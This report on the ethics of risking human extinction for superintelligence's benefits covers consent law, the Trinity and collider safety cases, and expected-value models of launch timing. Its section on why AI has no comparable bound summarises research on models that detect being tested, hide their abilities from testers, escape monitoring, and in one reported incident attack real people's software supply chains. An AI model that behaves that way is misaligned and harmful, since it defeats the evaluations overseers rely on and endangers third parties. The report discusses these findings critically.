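# The ethics of risking everyone's lives, without their consent, for a future benefit

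## The question and the terms needed to answer it

The ethics of risk is the part of moral philosophy that deals with acts that might harm other people, including acts that turn out to harm nobody. Most of its standard cases are small in scale, such as driving a car through a town or venting a chemical from a factory, but in a few cases the act might kill everyone. Physicists faced such a case in July 1945, when they set off the first nuclear explosion after concluding that it would very probably not ignite the atmosphere. Companies and states face another now as they try to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds humans in nearly all cognitive tasks. Superintelligence might cure most diseases and let people live much longer, but it might also cause human extinction, a fear that some of its builders share. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) lists the heads of OpenAI,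 Google DeepMind and Anthropic, three of the leading AI companies, among the signatories of a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) illustrates the problem with a taxi ride. A passenger is travelling with two close relatives when a bridge ahead begins to lift for a ship. The driver, annoyed at the delay, asks whether to try to jump the gap. The jump would save five minutes but carries a 1% chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would say no. For someone with forty years left to live, a 1% chance of death means losing nearly five months of life on average, far more than the five minutes saved.

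Häggström wrote this in August 2025 about GPT-5, which OpenAI was about to release. The release did not destroy the world, but he meant the comparison to cover the companies' whole push towards more advanced AI, and it fits superintelligence better than it fits GPT-5. The comparison also fails in several places, and most of the philosophical questions arise there.

The passenger knows the odds because the story supplies them, but nobody has a reliable figure for superintelligence. In decision theory, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007), a decision is "under risk" when the probabilities are available and "under uncertainty" when they are missing or only partly known. For AI, there are only personal estimates, and they vary. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of the field, as "kind of 50-50"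 on whether humanity will find a good way through. It also quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of civilization at 10% to 25%. The two estimates cover different outcomes. Amodei's includes trouble caused by people and states as well as by the AI itself, and a civilization can go badly wrong without everybody dying.

The two cases also differ in how much people stand to lose and gain. The driver risks the lives of four people, while the AI company risks the lives of eight billion. Häggström thinks this difference, like the others, calls for more restraint from the company than from the driver. That doesn't seem to follow, because each person also stands to gain far more. The taxi passengers would gain only five minutes, which is trivial compared with a life. But if superintelligence could deliver several centuries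 of good health, that would be a great deal compared with the few decades most people have left. Someone who refuses the jump could consistently accept a 1% risk for those extra centuries.

The last and plainest difference is that the driver asks his passengers first. Häggström points out that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has asked very few or none of the world's eight billion people. If the driver had accelerated without asking and the car had landed safely, his passengers would still have a grievance, even if the chance of a crash had been somewhat lower than 1%.

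### The terms

The driver who accelerates commits a *risk imposition*: an act that exposes another person to a chance of harm, whether or not the harm occurs. Someone who drops a brick from a tall building without looking down imposes a risk on whoever may be below, even if the brick lands on empty pavement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this example to argue that probabilities alone leave out something morally relevant. Dropping the brick carelessly and dropping it on someone deliberately are different wrongs, and it is hard to see how odds could express the difference. Likewise, a risk that people choose for themselves, a risk that others impose with their agreement, and a risk that others impose without it differ morally, even though the probability of harm can be the same in all three cases.

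In this report, a *catastrophe* is the death of all or nearly all people. The Black Death was not a catastrophe in this sense, but a pandemic that left only a few thousand survivors would be. The definition excludes a future in which people survive but no longer run their own affairs, which the *International AI Safety Report* mentions alongside extinction. Many people would think that future terrible too, but it helps to start with the right not to be killed, because the case for it is simpler than the case for a right to stay in charge.

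The *expected value* of an act is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Häggström calculates that if releasing a model had a one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people, the expected toll would be 8,000 deaths. He takes that figure seriously but doesn't treat it as decisive, because philosophers still dispute how to weigh a tiny probability of an enormous loss. Expected value also doesn't reflect how a risk is distributed among people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares exposing one person to a 90% chance of death with exposing each of a hundred people to a 1% chance. The expected deaths are 0.9 and 1, so a rule of minimizing expected deaths would favor exposing the one person, though many people would rather spread the risk.

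A further question is whose good to count. On the *person-affecting view*, an act is judged by its effects on people who exist or will exist whatever anyone chooses. On the *impersonal view*, a future can be better even if it is better for none of those people, for instance because more happy people live in it. If everyone alive freely decided to have no children and lived a long, contented life, there would be little to regret on the person-affecting view but an immense loss on the impersonal view. The disagreement matters a great deal for AI because extinction would prevent all later generations as well as killing the present one.

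The last two terms are *ex ante* and *ex post*. An ex ante judgment is based on each person's prospects before the outcome is known, and an ex post judgment is based on how each person fares in the possible outcomes. For example, a vaccine might protect a million children from a disease that would have killed a thousand of them, but itself kill one child. The vaccine improves every child's chances ex ante, but ex post one child dies from it, and anyone defending the vaccine must answer that child's complaint as well as the average child's.

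Ex post judgment in this sense is easy to confuse with hindsight, which is based only on what happened. Suppose engineers send a very heavy load over a bridge that has a 50% chance of collapsing, and the bridge holds. Judging by hindsight, their decision was right, but almost nobody believes that. Ex post judgment also includes the people who would have been on the bridge if it had collapsed.

### A good gamble and an entitled gambler

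People arguing about AI often confuse two questions. The first is whether the chance of benefit is worth the chance of harm, and the second is whether this actor is entitled to take that gamble for everybody else. A yes to the first can feel like a yes to the second, but courts have long refused to draw that inference in medical cases.

In *Mulloy v. Hop Sang*, an Alberta case of 1935, a surgeon amputated the injured hand of a man who had refused an amputation. Once the patient was under anaesthetic, the surgeon had seen that the hand could not be saved and that blood poisoning would follow unless he operated at once, and two other physicians agreed. He later sued the patient for his fee. The trial judge accepted that the operation had been necessary, but dismissed the claim and awarded the patient $50 for trespass to the person. The appeal court upheld the ruling. The judge awarded nothing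 for lost wages or an artificial hand, because those losses came from the accident. The $50 was for operating without permission, since the decision was not the surgeon's to make even though his medical judgment was good.

The stakes were higher in the Ontario Court of Appeal's *Malette v. Shulman* (1990). Georgette Malette arrived at a hospital unconscious and bleeding heavily after a car crash. She was a Jehovah's Witness and carried a signed card that refused blood under any circumstances. Her doctor knew about the card and gave her transfusions anyway. The trial judge found that the doctor had acted competently and from good motives, and may well have saved her life, but still held him liable for battery and awarded her $20,000. The appeal judges agreed. They asked "by what authority could he administer the transfusions?", and his medical reasons, though sound, did not give him that authority.

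The same court said that the doctor could lawfully have transfused her if she had not been carrying the card. The law lets a doctor treat a patient without consent in an emergency when the patient can't decide, delay would endanger life or health, and a reasonable person would agree to the treatment. So authority can exist without actual consent, but it needs some basis beyond the treatment's likely success. The emergency basis no longer applies once the doctor knows that the patient has refused.

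A poor gamble can also be permissible. Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, imagines an old hermit with no family or friends who goes swimming for pleasure at some risk of drowning. The swim may be a poor gamble, but he is entitled to take it because the life at risk is his own and nobody else will feel the loss. Knutsson reviews the factors that the literature treats as relevant besides the size of the danger, including whether the person at risk consents, whether that person stands to benefit, and who decides. Risking someone else's life to make a fortune for oneself does badly on all of these, even if the chance of death is small.

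The two sides of a recent dispute about superintelligence each address a different one of the two questions. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, likens building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and calculates that people now alive could gain from it even at a high risk of extinction. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, a reply from the same year, objects that Bostrom says "not a word about consent" and asks for the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population. Both could be right, because Bostrom's calculation concerns whether the gamble is good for the people exposed to it, and he states that it does not by itself support any particular policy. But the surgical comparison makes it easy to forget that he left out consent, because his heart patient weighs the odds and decides for himself. Operating on eight billion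 people without asking them would be a different case, whatever the odds.

It is less clear how far the medical cases apply here. Malette could refuse blood without stopping anyone else's transfusion, but nobody can launch a superintelligence that affects only the people who agree to it. Häggström himself accepts that giving every person a veto would in effect prohibit any project that affects many people. The court cases establish that a good result does not give anyone the authority to act, but they leave open what would give that authority when a decision affects everyone at once.

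### The launch example

An invented case makes it possible to compare the arguments on the same facts. Eight billion people are alive, and one actor has a superintelligence ready to launch. The actor has three options:

- launch now, with a 10% risk of killing everyone;
- wait ten years and then launch, with a 2% risk of killing everyone;
- never launch.

If a launch succeeds, the average remaining life of the people then alive rises from 40 years to 1,400. While a launch is delayed, people continue to die of the usual causes.

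The 10% is in the range that people who worry about AI discuss. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty proposal, reports that many experts put the chance of extinction from future AI at around 10%. The 2% and the ten years are made up.

Both lifespans are Bostrom's assumptions. He gets 40 years by subtracting the median age of the world's population, a little over 30, from a life expectancy at birth of roughly 73, and rounding. To get 1,400 years, he assumes that superintelligence would produce medicine that could keep everyone as healthy as a healthy person in their early twenties in a rich country. About 0.07% of such people die each year. If that rate held for life, the average remaining lifespan would be 1 divided by 0.0007, or roughly 1,400 years. He calls this estimate conservative because superintelligence might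 also prevent many of the accidents and infections that kill the young, but the estimate depends on treatments that do not exist.

The example simplifies the real situation in other ways. The actor knows the odds, and either everyone dies or everyone thrives. The launch happens at a single moment, whereas a real launch would more likely be a long series of releases and upgrades, as Bostrom says of his own model. These simplifications mostly make the actor's choice easier than a real one would be. The example also leaves out competitors, but it is harder to say whether that makes the choice easier, because a rival who was about to launch would change what ten years of waiting could achieve.

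The first questions are how large the risk is and who has to show it, followed by what people would gain, both those alive now and those not yet born. The next are whether people have a right not to be endangered, whether they have consented or could, whether anyone could justify the gamble to each of them, and who could authorize it. Then comes the excuse AI developers give most readily, that someone else will go ahead if they don't.

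## Establishing how large the risk is, and who must show it

The actor in the launch example knows the odds, but nobody who builds a new technology does, so someone has to estimate them and someone has to decide whether the estimate is good enough to act on. Physicists have faced this at least twice with the whole planet at stake, before the first nuclear test and before they switched on two large particle colliders. Both times they judged the danger negligible, and no catastrophe followed. But a reckless gamble can also turn out well, so we should judge their decisions by how much they knew beforehand.

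### Trinity

In the summer of 1942 a small group of physicists met in Berkeley to discuss how to build an atomic bomb. One of them, Edward Teller, asked what the explosion would do to the air. Air is mostly nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei that collide hard enough can fuse and release energy. If that energy heated the neighboring air enough to cause more fusion, the reaction could spread through the whole atmosphere.

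J. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon lead the Los Alamos laboratory, took a train to consult his superior, Arthur Compton. Wiescher and Langanke (2024), in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, report that the two men decided they needed more experiments to rule out the danger. According to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, they kept working while they tried to estimate the risk, because they feared that Germany would build a bomb first.

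Hans Bethe, who headed the theoretical division at Los Alamos, did the first calculation. In a 1991 interview that Horgan published in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Bethe recalled finding the reaction "incredibly unlikely" in 1942. Teller later gave the problem to Emil Konopinski, who worked it out in more detail.

The physicists had to compare how fast fusion would heat the air with how fast the air would lose that heat as radiation. They had some measurements for the heat loss. Wiescher, in *The Manhattan Project and the Development of Nuclear Astrophysics*, describes secret wartime experiments at a Notre Dame accelerator that supported Compton's estimates of it. They had only theory for the heating, because nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse. Teller estimated the fusion rate from the size of the nucleus and the chance that two nuclei would overcome their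 electrical repulsion. Wiescher calls the estimate crude but probably a reliable upper limit. Physicists at Oak Ridge measured the rate in the early 1950s, years after the test, and the danger turned out to be even smaller than Teller had assumed.

People often cite a report by Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin as the safety case for Trinity, but the three completed it in August 1946, thirteen months after the explosion. Häggström gets the order wrong by describing the test as going ahead despite the report's doubts. The report concluded that the air would always lose energy faster than fusion supplied it. The ratio of losses to gains, which the report called the safety factor, shrank as the temperature rose and fell to about 1.6 just above 10 million electronvolts. That is more than 100 billion degrees, far hotter than the roughly one million degrees that Bethe (1946) gave for the air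 around an atomic bomb in a public article that March.

Even so, the report ended by citing "the complexity of the argument and the absence of satisfactory experimental foundations" and called further work highly desirable. It is unclear how much of its reasoning had been written down by July 1945. That October, Teller wrote to the physicist Enrico Fermi that the risk had been greater at the first test than it would be with a hydrogen bomb, because in July they had been extrapolating further from known facts.

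The only number anyone has given for the risk at Trinity comes from a 1959 magazine article in which the novelist Pearl Buck reported a conversation with Compton. According to the passage, quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporizing the earth had exceeded "approximately three in one million", and the calculation came out slightly lower. Horgan gives the figure as one in three million, which is nine times smaller. Bethe wrote that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton, and that ignition was "not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible."

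Bethe is probably right about the interview. A three-in-a-million risk to the roughly 2.3 billion people alive in 1945 amounts to about 7,000 expected deaths, yet the same article reports Compton saying it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to take the chance at all. It is hard to see how he could have held both views. But "simply impossible" seems too strong for what anyone knew in July 1945, since, as Wiescher and Langanke note, the physicists could not rule ignition out entirely without data on the fusion rates.

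A handful of scientists settled the matter among themselves. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project for the army, ordered the test for July 16. *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* (2021) explains that if the test had been postponed, President Truman would have gone into the Potsdam conference without knowing whether he had a working bomb. Groves had certainly heard about the fear, because he was displeased that Fermi was taking joking bets on the end of the world. There seems to be no record of anyone raising it with Truman or another elected official, and the people living near the site did not know about the test. Hitler may have heard more than they did, since his armaments minister, Albert Speer, recalled that the physicist Werner Heisenberg would not promise that a chain reaction could be kept under control, and that Hitler was "plainly not delighted".

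### The colliders

The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York and the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, near Geneva, smash particles together at close to the speed of light. Critics feared that a collision might tip empty space into a lower energy state, which would spread at the speed of light and leave nothing alive. They also feared that it might create a strangelet, a clump of hypothetical matter that turns ordinary nuclei into more of itself, or a black hole that would swallow the earth.

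The main reply to these fears is the cosmic-ray argument. Particles from space constantly hit the Moon and the Earth's atmosphere, many with far more energy than a collider can produce, and these collisions have not destroyed the Moon.

*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) describes the repairs this argument has needed. A strangelet made by a cosmic ray hitting the Moon would be moving fast and might pass straight through, while one made in a head-on collision in a laboratory could be slow enough to settle in the earth. Arnon Dar and colleagues addressed this in 1999 by considering cosmic rays that collide with each other in open space. Magnetic fields would slow any strangelets from those collisions, new stars would absorb them, and the stars would then explode. Astronomers know roughly how often stars explode, which limits how common dangerous strangelets can be.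 This put the risk from RHIC below two in a billion per year.

After RHIC had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out another flaw in the safety argument. The earth's survival is weaker evidence than it looks, because even if such disasters destroyed most planets, everyone able to think about the question would be living on one that had survived. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this with a model of when planets form. If disasters were frequent, most observers would live on planets that had formed early. The earth formed rather late, which suggests that disasters are rare. Their new bound on the risk was less than one in a trillion per year.

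Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano (2008) gave three arguments that black holes made at the LHC would not endanger the earth, each needed only if the ones before it fail. First, several theories imply that a tiny black hole would evaporate at once. Second, if it didn't evaporate, it would probably keep an electric charge, and in that case cosmic rays would already have produced black holes that got stuck in the earth without destroying it. Third, if it neither evaporated nor kept its charge, either it would take longer to consume the earth than the earth will last anyway, or black holes like it would already have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers can still see.

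The laboratories decided for themselves that their machines were safe, as the Trinity physicists had, but they did it in public. Brookhaven commissioned a safety report and physicists published their calculations, so outsiders could check them. The physicist Adrian Kent did, and pointed out in 2004 that the Brookhaven report and versions of the Dar analysis misstated some of the probabilities. He also objected that these bounds are less reassuring when expressed as expected deaths. With six billion people alive, a bound on the risk of two in a billion per year allows for up to 12 expected deaths a year. The true figure may be zero, but no laboratory would get permission for an experiment known to kill 12 people a year.

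Opponents also sued to stop the colliders, and lost. In the best-known American case, a federal court in Hawaii dismissed a suit against the LHC in 2008 for lack of jurisdiction, without considering the physics. A judge who did consider it would have had little to rely on. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) notes that physicists never published odds for a black-hole disaster at the LHC, though Mangano gave a figure of less than 1 in 10<sup>40</sup> in a talk. But the chance of a mistake somewhere in the reasoning behind such a number is vastly greater than the number itself.

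### When the safety argument may be wrong

Ord and colleagues turned this worry into a formula. When a report puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion, it gives the chance *if its argument is sound*. Write X for the catastrophe and A for the argument being sound. The probability that matters for a decision is then

P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A).

P(X|A) is the report's own figure, the chance of catastrophe if its argument is sound, and P(X|not A) is the chance if the argument has a serious flaw. Suppose the report's figure is one in a billion, the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the risk is 1 in 1,000 if it is. The case where the argument is sound then adds about one in a billion to the total risk, and the case where it is flawed adds 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million. The total is about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure.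 With eight billion people alive, that is about 8,000 expected deaths instead of eight. Nearly all the risk comes from the possibility of a mistake, so making the report's figure more precise would barely change the total.

A 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw may be too low. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if all of them received as much scrutiny as papers in the top journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. The Dar analysis had about 30 steps. Even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step gives a 0.3% chance that the analysis fails.

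Extra uncertainty could raise or lower a claimed risk of 50%. But when the claimed risk is one in a billion, almost any other value is higher, so doubt about the argument raises the total. This holds even if the formula itself is doubtful. If there is a 90% chance that Ord and colleagues are wrong and the report's one in a billion should stand, the remaining 10% still raises the estimate to about one in ten million.

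The weak point is P(X|not A), the probability of disaster if the safety argument is flawed, which nobody knows how to estimate. For the LHC, Ord and colleagues supposed that society would tolerate 1,000 expected deaths and that the safety argument had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed. The risk given a flaw would then have to be under 0.15%, and they thought it too bold to assume this without further argument. That seems a bit unfair to the physicists, because a hole in a proof that something is safe is not evidence that it is dangerous. When Tegmark and Bostrom repaired the hole in the RHIC argument, the new bound on the risk was lower than the old one, and the Oak Ridge measurements also came out on the safe side. But mistakes do sometimes hide a real danger. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test expected 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had overlooked a reaction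 in one form of the lithium fuel. The fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

The correction usually matters most for tiny risks, since a small chance of error hardly changes a claimed risk of 10%. But it also matters for larger risks when the argument is weak. In the launch example, the second option is to wait ten years and then launch at a 2% risk. Suppose that figure depends on a safety method that has a one in five chance of not working, in which case the risk is still 10%. The risk after waiting is then 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 10%, or 3.6%. Waiting still looks much safer than launching now, but by less than in the original example.

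### One release after another

Häggström criticizes fixed limits on acceptable risk because companies release new AI models every few months, rather than launching a superintelligence once. One such limit is the "Faust parameter" of the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, the highest extinction risk he would accept from AI, which he puts at 2%. If 2% is acceptable for one model, it is presumably acceptable for the next one and for each competitor's models too. Häggström warns that after "a few dozen releases" humanity would more likely be extinct than alive.

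The arithmetic supports his objection if the risks are independent. If each release carries a 2% risk, the chance of surviving all 35 is 0.98^35, or about 49%. To keep the total risk at 2%, each release could carry a risk of only about 0.06%. So a limit does little to restrict the total risk unless it covers the whole program, including everyone else's releases. Aaronson's 2% was for AI development as a whole, so the objection applies to anyone who uses his number for a single model.

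The risks may not be independent, though. Suppose there is a 2% chance that some training method always produces murderous AI and a 98% chance that it never does. All the risk would then come from the first release, and the other 34 would add none. Real releases probably fall somewhere between this case and full independence. Surviving the early releases is some evidence that later ones are safe, but it may be weak evidence if each model is more capable than the last, because we can't tell from a model that was unable to take over what it would do if it were able to.

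### Why AI has no comparable bound

The cosmic-ray argument works because collisions more energetic than those in a particle collider already happen in nature without causing disaster. Superintelligence has no comparable record, because every AI so far has been weaker than the kind people worry about. There is also no equivalent of the energy balance that reassured Bethe, since no known law limits what a trained system will try to do.

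Some philosophers have tried to estimate the risk indirectly. Vredenburgh (2025), in *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle*, discusses a proposal by Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne to start by assuming that powerful AI will destroy humanity and then ask what might prevent it. They consider four ways humanity might survive. If each had a 50% chance of failing, even after the others had failed, the chance of destruction would be about 6%. If each had an 80% chance of failing, it would be 41%. The method makes people's assumptions easier to compare, but no measurement settles which assumptions are right.

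Developers rely mostly on testing instead. Häggström argues that no finite set of tests can cover everything users will ask of a model, that a capable model could hide its abilities or intentions from testers, and that running the model to test it creates some of the danger before the results are known. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI judged that the model was "probably not yet capable" of replicating itself and gathering resources, and added that the risks needed further research. Häggström sees a similarity to the 1946 report. OpenAI released the model anyway, and in this case the feared harm did not occur.

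The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models before release, says in a blog post, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), that developers cannot yet guarantee that AI agents will always behave as intended. It cites recent incidents, one of them during the institute's own testing, which show that agents sometimes do not. The technical report behind the post, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), finds that many of the properties that let people catch a misbehaving model are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

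Part of the difficulty is that models can tell when someone is testing them. A model can suspect a test and still behave normally, so whether the suspicion changes its behavior matters more than the suspicion itself. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports from Anthropic's own documentation that awareness of being tested appeared to shape a concrete choice in 43% of the audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. cheema complains that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of the size of the effect on behavior, or even of its direction. In terms of the formula, the chance that a safety argument built on these tests is flawed is far above 1 in 1,000, and the risk if it is flawed is unknown.

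Models can also make the opposite mistake and take a real situation for a simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines an incident in which an Anthropic model, during a UK AISI security test, tried to attack real people unconnected to the test by tampering with their software supply chain. When the researchers recreated the situation, the model often reasoned, for poor reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. So a developer can't assume that a model that behaves badly in a simulation would behave well in the real world. Bethe did not face this difficulty, because nitrogen nuclei react the same way whether or not a physicist is measuring them.

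### Who has to show what

Häggström thinks developers should bear the burden of showing convincingly that the risk is small before they deploy a model. There is a good case for this. The developer creates the danger and can avoid creating it. It also has the best access to the model and stands to profit from a launch, while the people exposed lack the data and cannot opt out of the risk. Wrongly holding back a safe model is a much less serious mistake than releasing a dangerous one, because the company can release the safe model later, but nobody can reverse the deaths a dangerous one causes.

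Percy Bridgman, a Nobel laureate in physics, took a similar view in 1946, when the US Navy was planning to set off an atomic bomb under water. He wrote to Bethe that to an outsider the case for running even the slightest risk of such a catastrophe looked "exceedingly weak". Bridgman admitted that he was not a nuclear physicist, and he was wrong about the water. But he was not clearly wrong to think that the people planning the test owed outsiders an explanation.

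The usual reply is that nobody can prove a negative. A developer can't prove that its model will never kill everyone, but neither can a pedestrian prove that crossing the road won't start a world war, so a rule demanding proof would forbid everything. Ord and colleagues consider a similar argument about dropping a pencil. They answer that there is no plausible way for a dropped pencil to destroy the world, so disaster is just as likely to follow from *not* dropping it, and the two possibilities cancel out. That answer doesn't work for superintelligence, because there is a plausible way for building it to kill everyone.

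The reply is also wrong to assume that meeting the burden requires proving a negative. Giddings and Mangano instead gave three largely separate reasons to think that the danger was tiny, published them, and let other physicists look for errors. A developer could be held to the same standard without being asked for certainty. But someone other than the developer should judge the result, because people who badly want a particular answer tend to build models that produce it, as Ord and colleagues observe.

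*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that when the possible harm is very large, even a warning with limited evidence should be enough to trigger the burden of proof. It compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which NASA launched in 1986 over the objections of engineers who feared that the cold would make its seals fail. Like people who warn about AI, those engineers had no large statistical trials to support them. The paper also answers the objection that this principle would let anyone halt anything by inventing a big enough disaster. It replies that, however we should treat tiny probabilities, the ones people claim for AI "are very far from tiny". This seems to be a good reason to investigate. Whether a warning also justifies stopping until the investigation is finished, as the US government did in 2014 when it paused funding for some pathogen experiments, depends on what would be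 lost by pausing.

A strict rule could have a large downside for superintelligence, because no developer can currently meet the burden of proof. Physicists could point to cosmic rays for the colliders and to an energy balance for the bomb, but a company with a powerful new model has only results from tests that the model may have anticipated. The rule would therefore work as a ban until a developer can meet the burden, which supporters of a ban may accept. But *Big Bang, Low Bar* also points out that when a choice can't be avoided, doing nothing is one of the options, and people have to judge it with the same rough estimates as the others. In the launch example, whoever chooses to wait has to count the people who die of old age and disease during those ten years.

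## Weighing the gain and the loss for people now alive

Opponents of superintelligence often compare building it to playing Russian roulette. Bostrom argues that the comparison is misleading because someone who refuses to play Russian roulette is safe, whereas people will go on dying if they refuse to build superintelligence. About 170,000 people die every day, most of them from disease and old age.

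He prefers to compare it with heart surgery. Without a bypass, the patient can expect to live several more months, with the risk of a fatal heart attack rising a little each day. The operation carries a much higher risk of immediate death, but if it succeeds, the patient gains many years in better health. Whether and when to operate depends on, among other things, the patient's tolerance for risk and whether a more skillful surgeon is likely to become available.

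The comparison to a dying patient's operation is apt in that everyone now alive will die unless medicine improves enormously. But it exaggerates the urgency, since the patient has months left and the average person has 40 years. The patient's family would also survive a failed operation, but nobody would survive a failed launch. Bostrom sets that difference aside by taking the person-affecting view.

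### The break-even risk

The simplest version of the calculation compares launching at once with never launching. Let x be the chance that the launch kills everyone. If people have 40 years left without superintelligence and 1,400 with it, the launch raises their expected remaining life when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40.

Solving for x gives 1 − 40/1,400, so the launch comes out ahead at any risk below about 97%.

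The general version also allows for how good the years are. Let m0 be a person's yearly chance of dying before superintelligence, and m1 the yearly chance after a successful launch. Let q0 and q1 be the quality of a year of life before and after. If the yearly chance of dying never changes, the average remaining life is 1 divided by that chance. A person can therefore expect q0/m0 quality-adjusted years without a launch and (1 − x) × q1/m1 with one. The launch is better if

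x < 1 − (q0·m1)/(q1·m0).

With m0 at 1/40, m1 at 1/1,400 and equal quality of life before and after the launch, the threshold is again 97%. Doubling the quality of life after the launch raises it only to 98.6%, because 97% is already close to the maximum of 100%.

The threshold depends much more on how long people would live. If superintelligence added only 20 years, giving people 60 more years of life instead of 40, the threshold would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%, still well above the 10% risk in the launch example. On this measure, launching at a 10% risk is better than never launching if success adds more than about four and a half years to the average life.

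### When to launch

It is easy to find a better option than never launching, but harder to decide whether to wait. Bostrom assumes that safety research lowers the risk by a fixed percentage each year and that people keep dying at the usual rate until the launch.

In the launch example, an average person with a 1-in-40 yearly chance of death fares as follows:

- Launching now gives 0.9 × 1,400, or 1,260 expected years.
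- Waiting ten years gives about 1,077. The person has a 78% chance of surviving the wait, then a 98% chance of surviving the launch, and 0.78 × 0.98 × 1,400 is about 1,068. The years lived during the wait add about nine more.
- Never launching gives 40.

Launching now gives the average person a life expectancy more than 180 years longer than waiting would. Launching now would still be better even if ten years of research removed the risk completely, because the average person would have a 22% chance of dying during the wait, compared with a 10% chance of dying in the launch.

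In this model, waiting another year is worthwhile roughly when it reduces the risk of catastrophe by more than a person's chance of dying that year. Suppose the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year. The first year of waiting lowers the risk by five percentage points, while a person's chance of dying that year is 2.5%, so it is worth waiting. The best wait is 9.4 years, when the risk is still almost 19%. If the risk starts at 5%, the first year lowers it by only half a point, and it is best to launch at once. Very fast and very slow safety progress both shorten the wait. When the risk starts at 50%, the best wait is 1.7 years if research removes 90% of the remaining risk each year, because most of the risk is soon gone. If research removes only 1% a year, it is best not to wait at all.

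But the model's annual death rate of 2.5% is about three times too high for the next ten years. Among eight billion people, that rate would mean 200 million deaths a year, while the actual 170,000 deaths a day come to 62 million a year, or just under 0.8%. The model's rate is too high because it spreads deaths evenly over time, when most people die old.

In the launch example, about 620 million people would die during the ten-year wait at the actual death rate, and a 2% risk to the remaining 7.4 billion adds about 150 million expected deaths. The total is about 770 million, slightly less than the 800 million expected deaths from launching now at a 10% risk. Waiting gives each person about 1,270 expected years of life, compared with 1,260 from launching now. If the risk fell steadily from 10% to 2% over the ten years, waiting about five years would be best.

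Longer waits gain even more in other cases. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, Bostrom's best wait is eight months, but using the actual death rate lengthens it to about ten years. So his finding that the best delays are usually short depends heavily on a simplification about when people die. An average also hides that waiting mainly harms the old, which becomes important when the gamble has to be justified to each person.

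### Discounting, quality of life and risk aversion

Bostrom refines the timing model in several ways. The table shows the best waiting times it gives when the risk falls by a tenth each year. Each row uses the 2.5% death rate and keeps the changes from the rows above it.

| Model | Risk starts at 20% | Risk starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | Wait 8 months | Wait 9.4 years |
| Future years discounted by 3% a year | Wait 2.6 years | Wait 11.3 years |
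| Life twice as good after launch | Launch at once | Wait 6.7 years |
| Moderate risk aversion | Wait 1.1 years | Wait 8.4 years |

Discounting means caring less about a year of life the further away it is. Discounting favors waiting, because most of the benefit of a successful launch lies centuries ahead, while the danger is immediate. At 3% a year, 1,400 years of life are worth about as much as 33 undiscounted years, and 40 years are worth about 18, so the threshold for launching now rather than never falls from 97% to about 44%. A modest discount rate therefore lowers the threshold by more than doubling the quality of life changes it, but still leaves it far above 10%.

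A better life after the launch favors going sooner, but only up to a point. With 3% discounting and risk that falls by a tenth each year, it is best to wait whenever the risk is above about 34%, however good life would be afterwards. When the benefit is that large, the chance of reaching it matters most, and waiting improves that chance. If life after the launch would be sufficiently better than life before it, the effect of discounting also reverses and favors launching sooner, because an impatient person wants the better life to start soon.

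Risk aversion favors waiting. Bostrom notes that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or killed them at once. He models this by assuming that the value of living x more years is proportional to x^(1−γ), where γ measures how quickly extra years lose value. If γ is 0, a life of 1,400 years is worth 35 times as much as one of 40. If γ is 0.26, a typical estimate from health economics, it is worth about 14 times as much, and if γ is 0.8, only about twice as much.

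Without discounting, the threshold for launching now rather than never becomes 1 − (40/1,400)^(1−γ), which is about 93% at a curvature of 0.26 and about 51% at 0.8. A curvature of 0.8 may describe many people better. Someone with a curvature of 0.26 would accept up to a 40% chance of immediate death to double their remaining life, and it is hard to believe that most people would. Someone with a curvature of 0.8 would accept at most 13%. The threshold drops to 10% only for someone who would accept no more than about a 2% chance of death to double their remaining life. Such people surely exist, and for them launching at a 10% risk is no better than never launching.

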